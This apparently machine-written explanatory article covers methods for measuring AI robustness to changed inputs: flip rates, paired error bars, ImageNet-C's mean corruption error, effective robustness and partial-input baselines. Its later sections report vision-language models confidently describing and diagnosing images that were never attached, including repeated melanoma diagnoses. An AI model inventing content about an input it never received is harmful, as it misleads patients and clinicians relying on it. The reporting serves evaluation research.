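# Measuring how robust AI models are to changed inputs, and combining the results into one score

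## What it means to perturb an input and measure robustness

Robustness testing means changing an AI model's input in a controlled way and recording how its answers change. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance despite such changes. It distinguishes robustness from reliability, which it defines as the consistency of a model's outputs.

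Most published results for AI models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known right answers. The usual result is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. A robustness test runs the same benchmark at least twice. The model answers the original questions in the baseline condition and perturbed questions in the other. A perturbation may be a few typing errors, a new order of the answer options or the removal of an image. The tester then compares the two sets of answers.

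Robustness is worth measuring because trivial changes to an input can move benchmark scores. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brittlebench* that a typo or an extra space can shift one model's score on one benchmark by several points, while fractions of a point often decide comparisons between models. Some perturbations, though, don't resemble anything a model would meet in use. Only 11 of the 33 medical robustness studies that Chang and colleagues reviewed used scenarios that mimic plausible clinical interactions.

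### Drops, flips and guessing

The accuracy drop is baseline accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop is the accuracy drop divided by baseline accuracy. A model that goes from 90% to 80% and one that goes from 50% to 40% both drop 10 points, but the relative drop is 11% for the first and 20% for the second. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) also uses a threshold relative to the baseline. It defines a model's "collapse point" as the mildest level of perturbation at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's baseline, so the threshold is 72% for a model that starts at 90% and 40% for one that starts at 50%.

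Neither version of the drop accounts for guessing. With five answer options, random guessing gets 20% right on average, which is called the chance level. The model that fell from 50% to 40% started 30 points above chance and lost a third of that margin, while the model that fell from 90% to 80% started 70 points above chance and lost a seventh. A very weak model can look steady just because its accuracy has little room to fall. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The model's answers barely changed under perturbation, but its baseline accuracy was 3.8%.

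The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes between the two conditions. Measuring it requires no answer key, but it still depends indirectly on accuracy, because an answer that is right in both conditions cannot have flipped. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, and a model with 95% accuracy in both conditions can flip on at most 10% of questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of answer order in multiple-choice tests, warns that this cap alone can make accurate models look more stable.

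### Three kinds of test

Whether a flip or a drop is bad news depends on what the perturbation did to the question.

| Test | What the perturbation does | What a sound model does | What a large accuracy drop means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | Leaves the right answer as it was | Keeps its answer | A fault |
| Substitution test | Changes the evidence so that a different answer becomes right | Moves to the new answer | A fault, if the tester marks against the new answer |
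| Necessity test | Removes information that the question depends on | Declines to answer, or falls to chance level | The expected result |

Invariance and substitution tests take much of their present form from CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They adapted it from a software engineering practice that checks how two outputs relate to each other, often without the tester needing to know the right answer. One invariance test replaced place names in tweets sent to airlines, for example changing "Cuba" to "Canada". The sentiment should have stayed the same, but Google's commercial sentiment model failed in 20.8% of cases. CheckList also has "directional expectation" tests, in which the output should change in a known way. When the testers added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet, Google's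 model rated the result as noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

Directional expectation is broader than substitution because it may specify only the direction in which the answer should change. Some of CheckList's examples specify the new answer, though. For instance, two duplicate questions about the population of England stop being duplicates when "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in one of them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) has experts make small edits to test items so that the right answer changes.

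An invariance test depends on the claim that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues require that a perturbation neither change the expected answer nor remove information needed to reach it. They had a language model judge samples of every perturbation, with human experts checking the riskiest ones, and found all crucial information intact in 99.8% of the judged cases. Without such a check, a paraphrase that drops a number turns an invariance test into a necessity test without anyone noticing.

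A model that never changes its answer passes every invariance test, and substitution tests are meant to catch it. *VisualFLIP* (2026) uses pairs of images that share a question but have different right answers. If a model ignores the image and gives the same answer to both, and that answer is right for one of them, it scores 50% when the tester marks each image separately and zero when the tester requires both to be right. The benchmark also reports a "collapse rate", which is the share of pairs with the same answer for both images, among pairs where the model got at least one right. This model's collapse rate is 100%. Its flip rate is zero, which would be a perfect result if only the formatting had changed. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which tests models that grade other models' work, therefore runs both kinds of test. The verdict should flip when an answer's meaning is inverted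 and stay the same when only the layout differs.

Research on unanswerable questions also uses necessity tests. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) illustrates two opposite faults with the question of which city in America was the largest in the 1790s. A model may lose the right answer when "1790s" becomes "nineties of the 18th century", or keep its answer when "America" becomes "Canada", which makes the question unanswerable. Golsefid's framework likewise combines six families of perturbation that preserve the answer with a seventh that makes the problem unanswerable. In the seventh, a response earns full marks for flagging this and none for a confident answer. The four models in the study reliably refused when essential information was missing, but tended to calculate a result when the premise was impossible.

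Multiple-choice tests often offer no way to decline, so a model without the necessary information can only guess, which yields about 20% on five-option questions. A fall from 80% to 22% on such questions would be a disastrous result if the tester had only changed the formatting. If the tester had removed an X-ray that the questions were about, 22% would be roughly the score one would hope for, and a score of 78% would need explaining.

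### Forty changed answers behind a two-point drop

In a hypothetical invariance test, a model answers 200 five-option questions and gets 160 right, or 80%. After the perturbation it gets 156 right, or 78%, so accuracy drops by 2 points. A question-by-question comparison of the two runs shows that 22 answers went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. Correctness changed on 40 questions, a fifth of the test, but the accuracy drop reflects only the net loss of four correct answers.

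*TIVS* (2026), a study of models that process images, puts the bookkeeping into two identities:

number of questions × change in accuracy = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong)

number of questions × flip rate = (wrong to right) + (right to wrong)

The identity for accuracy always holds, but the one for the flip rate holds only when there are two possible answers. With five options, a model can also switch from one wrong answer, or distractor, to another. In the invented case, the model got 22 questions wrong in both runs, and any number of those answers may have changed, so the flip rate is between 20% and 31%. Definitions of a flip differ on whether to include changes between wrong answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out and reports that including them would raise the number of flips by 43% on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark.

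It is surprising that gains nearly match losses. A model at 80% accuracy has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer that changes at random usually becomes another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues offer an explanation from their work on compression, which changes the model rather than the question. They measured the gap in probability between a model's most likely and second most likely options. For Llama2-70b chat on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. Under one form of compression, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. The same explanation plausibly holds when the input changes, though their experiments do not test that.

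Gains and losses in accuracy can also nearly cancel when inputs are changed. *perturber* (2026), a software tool for making such changes, includes an edit that swaps in easily confused words. This edit had a net effect on accuracy close to zero on every model, yet it changed around fifty answers on each. The flip rate also does not determine the drop in accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both flipped on about 19.5% of questions under one perturbation, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8.

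The evidence is mixed on whether instability comes from the question or the model. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) found that small image changes caused GPT-5.5 to change its answer 41 times, 31 of them on items where Qwen3-VL-8B, a far smaller model, also changed its answer. Zhang and colleagues put meaningless text in front of questions and found that the most affected items mostly differed between models.

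### How much of the drop is noise

The 2-point drop in the invented case does not show that the perturbation hurts the model. Another 200 questions of the same sort would have given a somewhat different figure, and the standard error estimates how different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that anyone comparing two models on the same questions work from the difference on each question. The method carries over to one model in two conditions. Let d be −1 for a question that went from right to wrong, +1 for one that went from wrong to right, and 0 for the rest. The mean of d is −4/200, or −0.02, and the paired standard error is

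SE = √[ Σ(d − mean)² / ((n − 1) × n) ]

The sum is 40 − 200 × 0.02², or 39.92. Dividing by 199 and then by 200 gives 0.0010, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.032, or about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 4.2. The data are compatible with either a harmful or a mildly helpful perturbation.

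Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would give a larger standard error, about 4.1 points. Pairing the results by question reduces the error because a hard question tends to be hard in both conditions, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. The remaining error depends mostly on how many answers changed correctness. At the rate of change in the example, distinguishing a 2-point drop from zero would take roughly 1,900 questions.

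Many models also vary their answers from one run to the next, so some of the 40 changes might have appeared if the tester had run the baseline condition twice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. When *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared reordering the options with repeating the test, only one model in the comparison, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often under reordering.

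Zhang and colleagues deal with the problem by sampling 20 baseline answers to each question. They draw simulated "before" and "after" groups from that one pool, measure the instability between them, and subtract it from the instability under the real perturbation. Some instability usually remains. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall, but its accuracy on each question still changed by an average of 4.6 points, up or down, after the correction.

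Five paraphrases each of 200 questions provide less independent evidence than 1,000 separate questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their variants. On one reading benchmark with groups of related questions, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

### The appeal of a single number

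Testing a model with a dozen perturbations gives a dozen separate drops in performance. Someone who has to compare models or decide whether a new version is fit for release would rather have one number. A composite score combines the results of several tests into one number. The simplest method is to take their mean, but there are others.

Miller's example, which concerns ability and not robustness, shows that averaging benchmark results gives a simple ranking but can mislead. It compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on one and trails by 3.1 and 2.7 on the others. The mean difference favours Dreadnought by 1.1 points, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. Real rankings have similar weaknesses. *evalci* (2026), a statistics package for model comparisons, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and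 found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

More data would fix that problem, but it would not fix the one caused by averaging different kinds of test. Imagine two models with 75% baseline accuracy on five-option questions that depend on an image. Model A loses 2 points when the tester changes the formatting and 50 when the tester removes the images. Model B loses 20 and 32. The mean drop is 26 points for both, although model A did better on each test, since accuracy should stay the same under new formatting and fall to about chance level without the images. One could reverse the scoring of the image-removal test so that a large drop counts in a model's favour. One would still have to decide whether a point lost near chance level should weigh the same as a point lost from 90%, and whether a weakness should count twice when two tests measure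 nearly the same one. Before using a composite score to compare models, one therefore needs to establish what must be true of the tests for their average to be meaningful.

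## Corrupted photographs and the mean corruption error

The mean corruption error is a composite score for models that classify photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, along with a test set called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object categories. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test. These are invariance tests, because a model should still classify a corrupted photograph of a frog as a frog. The highest severities may not fit this category, because Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as running from "negligible to pulverizing", and a picture that nobody can recognise belongs in a necessity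 test.

### From 75 error rates to one number

The calculation starts with a single type of corruption. The tester measures the model's error rate (100% minus its accuracy) at each of the five severities and adds up the results. The tester then does the same for a reference model and divides the first sum by the second:

corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of the reference model's five error rates)

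The mean corruption error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rates adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of the photographs with impulse noise, which scatters stray bright and dark pixels over the image, but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors, so one extra percentage point of error on brightness raises a model's score 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise.

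The relative version first subtracts the error on clean images:

relative corruption error = sum of (model's error at each severity − model's clean error) / sum of (reference model's error at each severity − reference model's clean error)

The formula as printed in 2019 has no inner brackets, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error once rather than at every severity. *RECAP* (2026), which applies the measure to handwritten digits, includes the brackets, and the published figures fit subtraction at every severity. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50, a network from 2015, has a corruption error of 80 and AlexNet has an average error of 88.6%, so ResNet-50's average error must be about 70.9%. The clean error rates are 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Subtracting them at every severity gives (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or 104 after multiplying by 100, which is the published value.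 Subtracting them once would give 83.

### Better on one measure, worse on the other

| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 is much better than AlexNet on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. AlexNet's error rates on the 15 corruptions, listed in the paper's appendix, average 78.9%. Multiplying each one by ResNet-50's ratio for that corruption gives ResNet-50 an average of about 61%. ResNet-50's error rate is therefore about 18 points lower than AlexNet's on corrupted photographs, but it was already 19.6 points lower on clean ones, so corruption adds slightly more to ResNet-50's error (about 37 points) than to AlexNet's (about 35). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded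 that most of the apparent gain in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet-50 came from better accuracy.

The lower rows of the table show that this was not true of every later network. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has better scores on both corruption measures.

Like the plain accuracy drop, the relative version makes very weak models look robust. A model that guesses at random among the 1,000 categories would get a seemingly perfect score of about zero. The measure also becomes erratic when the reference model hardly deteriorates. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17 points, and SqueezeNet, a small network, has a relative corruption error of 229 for that corruption. That one value raises SqueezeNet's overall relative score from 110, the average of its other 14 values, to 117.9.

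### Equal scores, opposite weaknesses

Suppose that a test has only two corruptions, and take each model's average error over the five severities.

| Model | Error with noise | Error with blur | Ratios to reference | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 50% | 100 and 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 40% | 45% | 50 and 90 | 70 |
| Model B | 72% | 25% | 90 and 50 | 70 |

These invented models have the same score, but A is much better for a camera that works in poor light, where noise is common, and B is better for one that is often out of focus. The average would be a fair guide only if the two corruptions were about equally common and equally harmful in use.

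The tie also depends on the reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do, and *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which uses a ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet, points out that the choice does not change how models rank on any single corruption. But it can change how they rank on the average. If the reference model misclassifies 90% of the noisy images and 40% of the blurred ones, model A scores 78 and model B scores 71.

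Researchers still use the measure, including outside photography. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) applies both versions to forecasts from faulty sensor data, with a simple seasonal forecast as the reference, and notes that neither version defines the worst case. *CLEAR* (2026) drops the reference model. It tests models that handle both images and text on 16 corruptions at three severities and reports a plain average for each severity. These averages show how performance changes with severity, but they would still hide the difference between models A and B.

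### The average depends on the choice of corruptions

A model can do well on ImageNet-C because its training happened to resemble the test. Many developers train on randomly altered copies of images, a practice called augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test's own corruptions, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that excluding those exact corruptions is not enough. In one of their experiments, models trained without any motion blur did better on it after training on overlaid, shifted copies of images, which look much like motion blur.

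To test how far such gains carry over, they created 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C, judged by a neural network's internal representation of the images. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have about the same error on both sets, and its error was 57.7% on the new set and 58.1% on ImageNet-C. All seven augmentation methods they tested on ImageNet had higher error on the new set than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 points.

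The ranking also changed. On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, had an error of 49.3%, and AutoAugment, which uses a learned mix of alterations, had 55.0%. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian had 56.6% and AutoAugment had 55.7%. These small gains over ordinary training came almost entirely from two of the ten corruptions. Without those two, both methods would have had an error of about 57%, the same as ordinary training.

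This is good evidence that the choice of corruptions matters. Five models that relied mainly on something other than augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, so it was not simply harder. Some of the gains were real, though, since AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image, still had an error on the new set more than 5 points below that of ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other test data and holding some back until the final evaluation.

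That is difficult when the training data come from the open web, which is full of blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore built *LAION-C* from six distortions that they considered too strange to be common online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The scores of nine models trained on a large web collection had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on older tests of this kind. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. However, the distortions are less realistic, because no ordinary camera fault produces such images.

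### Separating robustness from accuracy

The second objection is that a model may make fewer errors on corrupted images only because it makes fewer errors on all images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a changed one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the changed test, even though its accuracy fell by 14 points and the first model's fell by only 5.

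Comparing the drops would not settle the matter either, since more accurate models might normally lose more or less than others. Taori and colleagues instead ask how well a model does compared with what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

The prediction comes from a trend line fitted to models trained without special robustness methods. If the line predicts 70% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 80% for one with 90%, the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4. The relative corruption error also accounts for standard accuracy, but it compares every model's deterioration with AlexNet's, whereas effective robustness compares each model's result with the one predicted from its own standard accuracy.

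Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. For ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test, the trend line fitted the 78 standard models almost perfectly. Architecture made little difference beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. Among models outside the standard group, the correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, but none predicted consistently across the natural test sets.

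ImageNet-C can still be useful to someone who expects noise or fog, but the weak correlation means that an average over many artificial corruptions is a poor substitute for testing on new photographs. Effective robustness also needs a second measure alongside it, because a method can raise it while lowering the model's accuracy. Models trained to resist adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of video frames. The ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than without that training.

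High accuracy on clean images also does not guarantee a good corruption score. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test of Tamil handwriting recognition, two of the nine networks tested had over 97% accuracy on clean characters but the worst mean corruption errors, 155 and 185, compared with 100 for the reference network.

### Graded corruption for models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 of them in 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven simple changes such as flipping the image. How severe a corruption looked to people was a weak guide to how difficult it was for the models. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, mild glass blur lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of 8.1 points, while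 severe darkening lowered them by 1.6.

They also replaced the reference model, instead dividing each accuracy drop by the accuracy the model gains from seeing the image. As with AlexNet and JPEG compression, a small divisor can greatly inflate the score. Gemma-3-12B scored 6.4% on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro, a harder test on which seeing the image helped it much less. Multiplying these scores by their divisors gives average drops of 2.8 and 2.6 points, so the model lost almost the same amount of accuracy on both tests.

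In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) corrupted medical images to different degrees. They added five kinds of artefact (noise, motion, uneven intensity, cropping and rotation) to 200 brain MRI scans, 200 retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT) and 200 chest X-rays. Half of each set was normal and half diseased. Weak artefacts left the image readable, so a robust model should have kept its diagnosis. Strong artefacts were meant to make diagnosis impossible, so the model should have reported poor image quality. The models tested were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, and the medical models BiomedCLIP and MedGemma.

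| Images | Average accuracy, originals | Average change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.34% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.06% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.46% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative to the original accuracy, not in percentage points. With only two possible diagnoses, the chance level is 50%, and the models started not far above it. Among the results Cheng and colleagues highlight for artificially added weak artefacts, the worst was BiomedCLIP's on noisy chest X-rays, where accuracy fell from 76.0% to 46.6%. They report this as a 38.5% drop, which may understate the loss, because the model was then no more accurate than a coin toss.

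The average change for MRI is small partly because gains and losses offset each other. Cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%, to 73.9%, perhaps because it removed empty background around the brain. Cheng and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for this gain, but with 200 images it is only about 1.9 standard errors if one treats the two runs as independent. A paired comparison might give stronger evidence. Uneven intensity raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MRI by 8.9%, and Cheng and colleagues suggest a different explanation for this gain. The scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, and some models refused less often when the images had weak artefacts. Part of the measured change may therefore reflect willingness to answer rather than ability to read a scan.

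The detection rates vary just as widely. The older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of the MRI scans with strong noise and none of those with strong rotation.

Cheng and colleagues also tested photographs of the retina with natural artefacts. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower on poor but readable photographs than on good ones. These artefacts are more realistic than artificial ones, but the good and poor sets contain different photographs, so some of the gap could come from harder cases in the poor set.

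## Removing the question or the image

A partial-input test is a necessity test that uses the most extreme form of corruption. It deletes a whole part of the input, such as the image, and measures how far accuracy stays above chance.

Chance level can be too low a baseline. If the correct answer is Yes for 60% of a test's yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers Yes scores 60% without using the question or the image. Testers therefore also report the score from always giving the most common answer, called the majority-class baseline.

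### Sentence pairs, answer options and exam questions

The test became common in research on natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, makes it false or leaves it open. Without the premise, the model should not be able to tell which. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, where always choosing the most common answer gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it got about 53% right, against a baseline of 35%.

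The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they often used a negation such as "nobody". For a hypothesis that the premise left open, they often added a purpose, as in "to catch a stick", which also made the sentence longer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that models that weren't shown the premise significantly beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. Having a language model write the sentences doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs that GPT-4 wrote.

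In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) deleted the questions from multiple-choice tests and gave models only the answer options. Across three datasets and four language models, accuracy beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. The researchers found no strong evidence that memorisation alone explained this. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options, which is a kind of reasoning, but not the kind the test was meant to measure.

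Researchers then began using text-only checks to build image benchmarks. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that Gemini Pro got 42.9% on MMMU, a college-level exam with pictures, without seeing the pictures. To build MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions, they filtered out questions that language models could answer from the text and had people review the rest. MMMU-Pro, a 2024 revision of MMMU, also excludes questions that text-only models could solve.

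Such a filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering could answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on MMMU-Pro without images, and GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (48%) correctly. They describe the questions as having four options, which would put chance level at 25%.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Asadi and colleagues use the word "mirage" for an answer that describes a missing image without expressing doubt. They sent models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching the images. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. For example, Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and diagnosed a stroke from an MRI scan, though it had received neither image.

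To measure the effect on benchmarks, they define a score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Four models averaged 70–80% on this score across six benchmarks, and medical benchmarks tended to have the highest values. But the score doesn't correct for guessing. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, so its mirage score is 67%. Subtracting the 20% chance level from both figures lowers the score to 53% (23.9 / 45.5). The distortion is greater on VQA-RAD, a radiology test whose questions here had yes-or-no answers. A model that got 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. Medical benchmarks may therefore look weak partly because their questions have few options.

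Asadi and colleagues also write that every model scored more points without images than it gained when images were added. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini-3-Pro on two benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, for instance, it answered 37.9% of questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. When three models were compared, it left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM. Some of the discarded questions were answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would discard them all. The remaining questions are also unusually misleading, because every model answered them wrongly without the image. On MicroVQA,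 a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remaining questions, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise against reading these scores as absolute measures.

### When the prompt claims that an image is attached

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked what such invented answers depend on. He sent Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a prompt that began "number of image attachments: 1" but attached no image. The prompt asked for a description and a final diagnosis of a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a "skin mole". One version gave no patient details, and twelve others stated an age (32 or 65), a sex and a race (white, Black or brown). He ran each version 100 times for each model and kind of image, for a total of 11,700 calls. The models had to reply in a fixed format with a diagnosis field, which they could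 leave empty.

The results in *Hearsay* differ sharply between models, although its abstract states that frontier models "do not abstain". GPT-5.4 named a disease at least some of the time in all 36 combinations of patient description and image type. Claude did so in only 6 of the 36, and Gemini almost never did. But Claude's few failures were severe. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude returned melanoma in 94 of 100 calls. It declined every time when the prompt gave no patient details.

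Vohra then changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in the prompt about the 65-year-old white man, and Claude declined in all 100 calls. The same change had little effect on GPT-5.4. For a 65-year-old brown woman, the model named seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, in 62% of calls with "mole" and 65% with "lesion". Testing only one of the two words could have made Claude's behaviour look either very poor or perfect.

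Vohra's follow-up, *Absent-Byte Diagnoses* (2026), tests the effect of falsely claiming that an image is attached. According to Distractify's *Siddharth Vohra*, an admiring profile, five models filled in the diagnosis field in 617 of 3,000 calls that made the false claim, and in none of 19,350 control calls in which the prompt stated that there was no image. If the control calls were independent, the true rate for them is below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, so the false claim evidently has a large effect. Distractify also attributes the problem to the mismatch between the claim and the missing image "rather than the models". The results in *Hearsay* do not support that, because the same false claim had a large effect on GPT-5.4 and hardly any on Gemini.

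Prompt wording also affects accuracy on benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three benchmarks without images, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a note that the image was missing and a request for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the note on all three. Researchers often use a prompt like the second one to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes of operation, but they made this comparison on only one model, and a changed prompt can shift accuracy for other reasons.

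### Clues, memory and base rates

A model can score above chance without the image by using clues in the dataset, memorised test items or base rates (how common each answer is). Clues and memorised items make the benchmark a poor measure of ability. Using base rates can be sensible, as when a doctor who knows only a patient's age and symptoms makes a reasonable guess.

Asadi and colleagues have good evidence that the text of the questions contains clues to the answers. They trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. The model may have learned real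 medical base rates as well as the question writers' habits, and the experiment does not separate the two.

Memorisation is harder to establish. Wu and Ryu (2026) audited medical benchmarks whose images and questions had been free to download for three to seven years. They report some contamination, but they also report that some detection methods failed when checked against controls. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The model may have memorised the items, or it may only have learned the style of each benchmark.

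Base rates may explain some of Vohra's results, because melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black Americans. Vohra writes that he cannot tell from his data whether the results reflect bias or a well-calibrated estimate of prevalence. The size of the melanoma effect is evidence against good calibration, however. Most moles are harmless even in older white men, so a model would not answer melanoma 94 times out of 100 if it answered in proportion to the base rates or always gave the most probable diagnosis.

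A balanced test can expose answers that rest only on base rates. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One system, MedGemma-27B-text, received only the text. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions for which the finding was always present, higher than any multimodal system that used the image. On 1,400 other questions, 650 of which had the answer Yes, it scored 46.4%, lower than always answering No would have scored. The model answered Yes to 92.6% of all questions about whether a finding was present, so its high score on the first group required no knowledge of the patients.

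### Does the model ignore the image when it has one?

A model that succeeds without an input may still use that input when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue this in *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. They edited premises to make 600 test examples and checked whether a language inference model could override the answer that the hypothesis alone suggested. The model responded to the edited premises, even though the hypotheses in its training data were full of clues to the answer.

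The results of Gururangan and colleagues also fit this reply. They split SNLI pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong, and then tested models that read both sentences. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. It relied on the clues to some extent, but the clues that the classifier had found cannot explain its score on the hard pairs, where they pointed to the wrong answer. It may still have picked up subtler clues.

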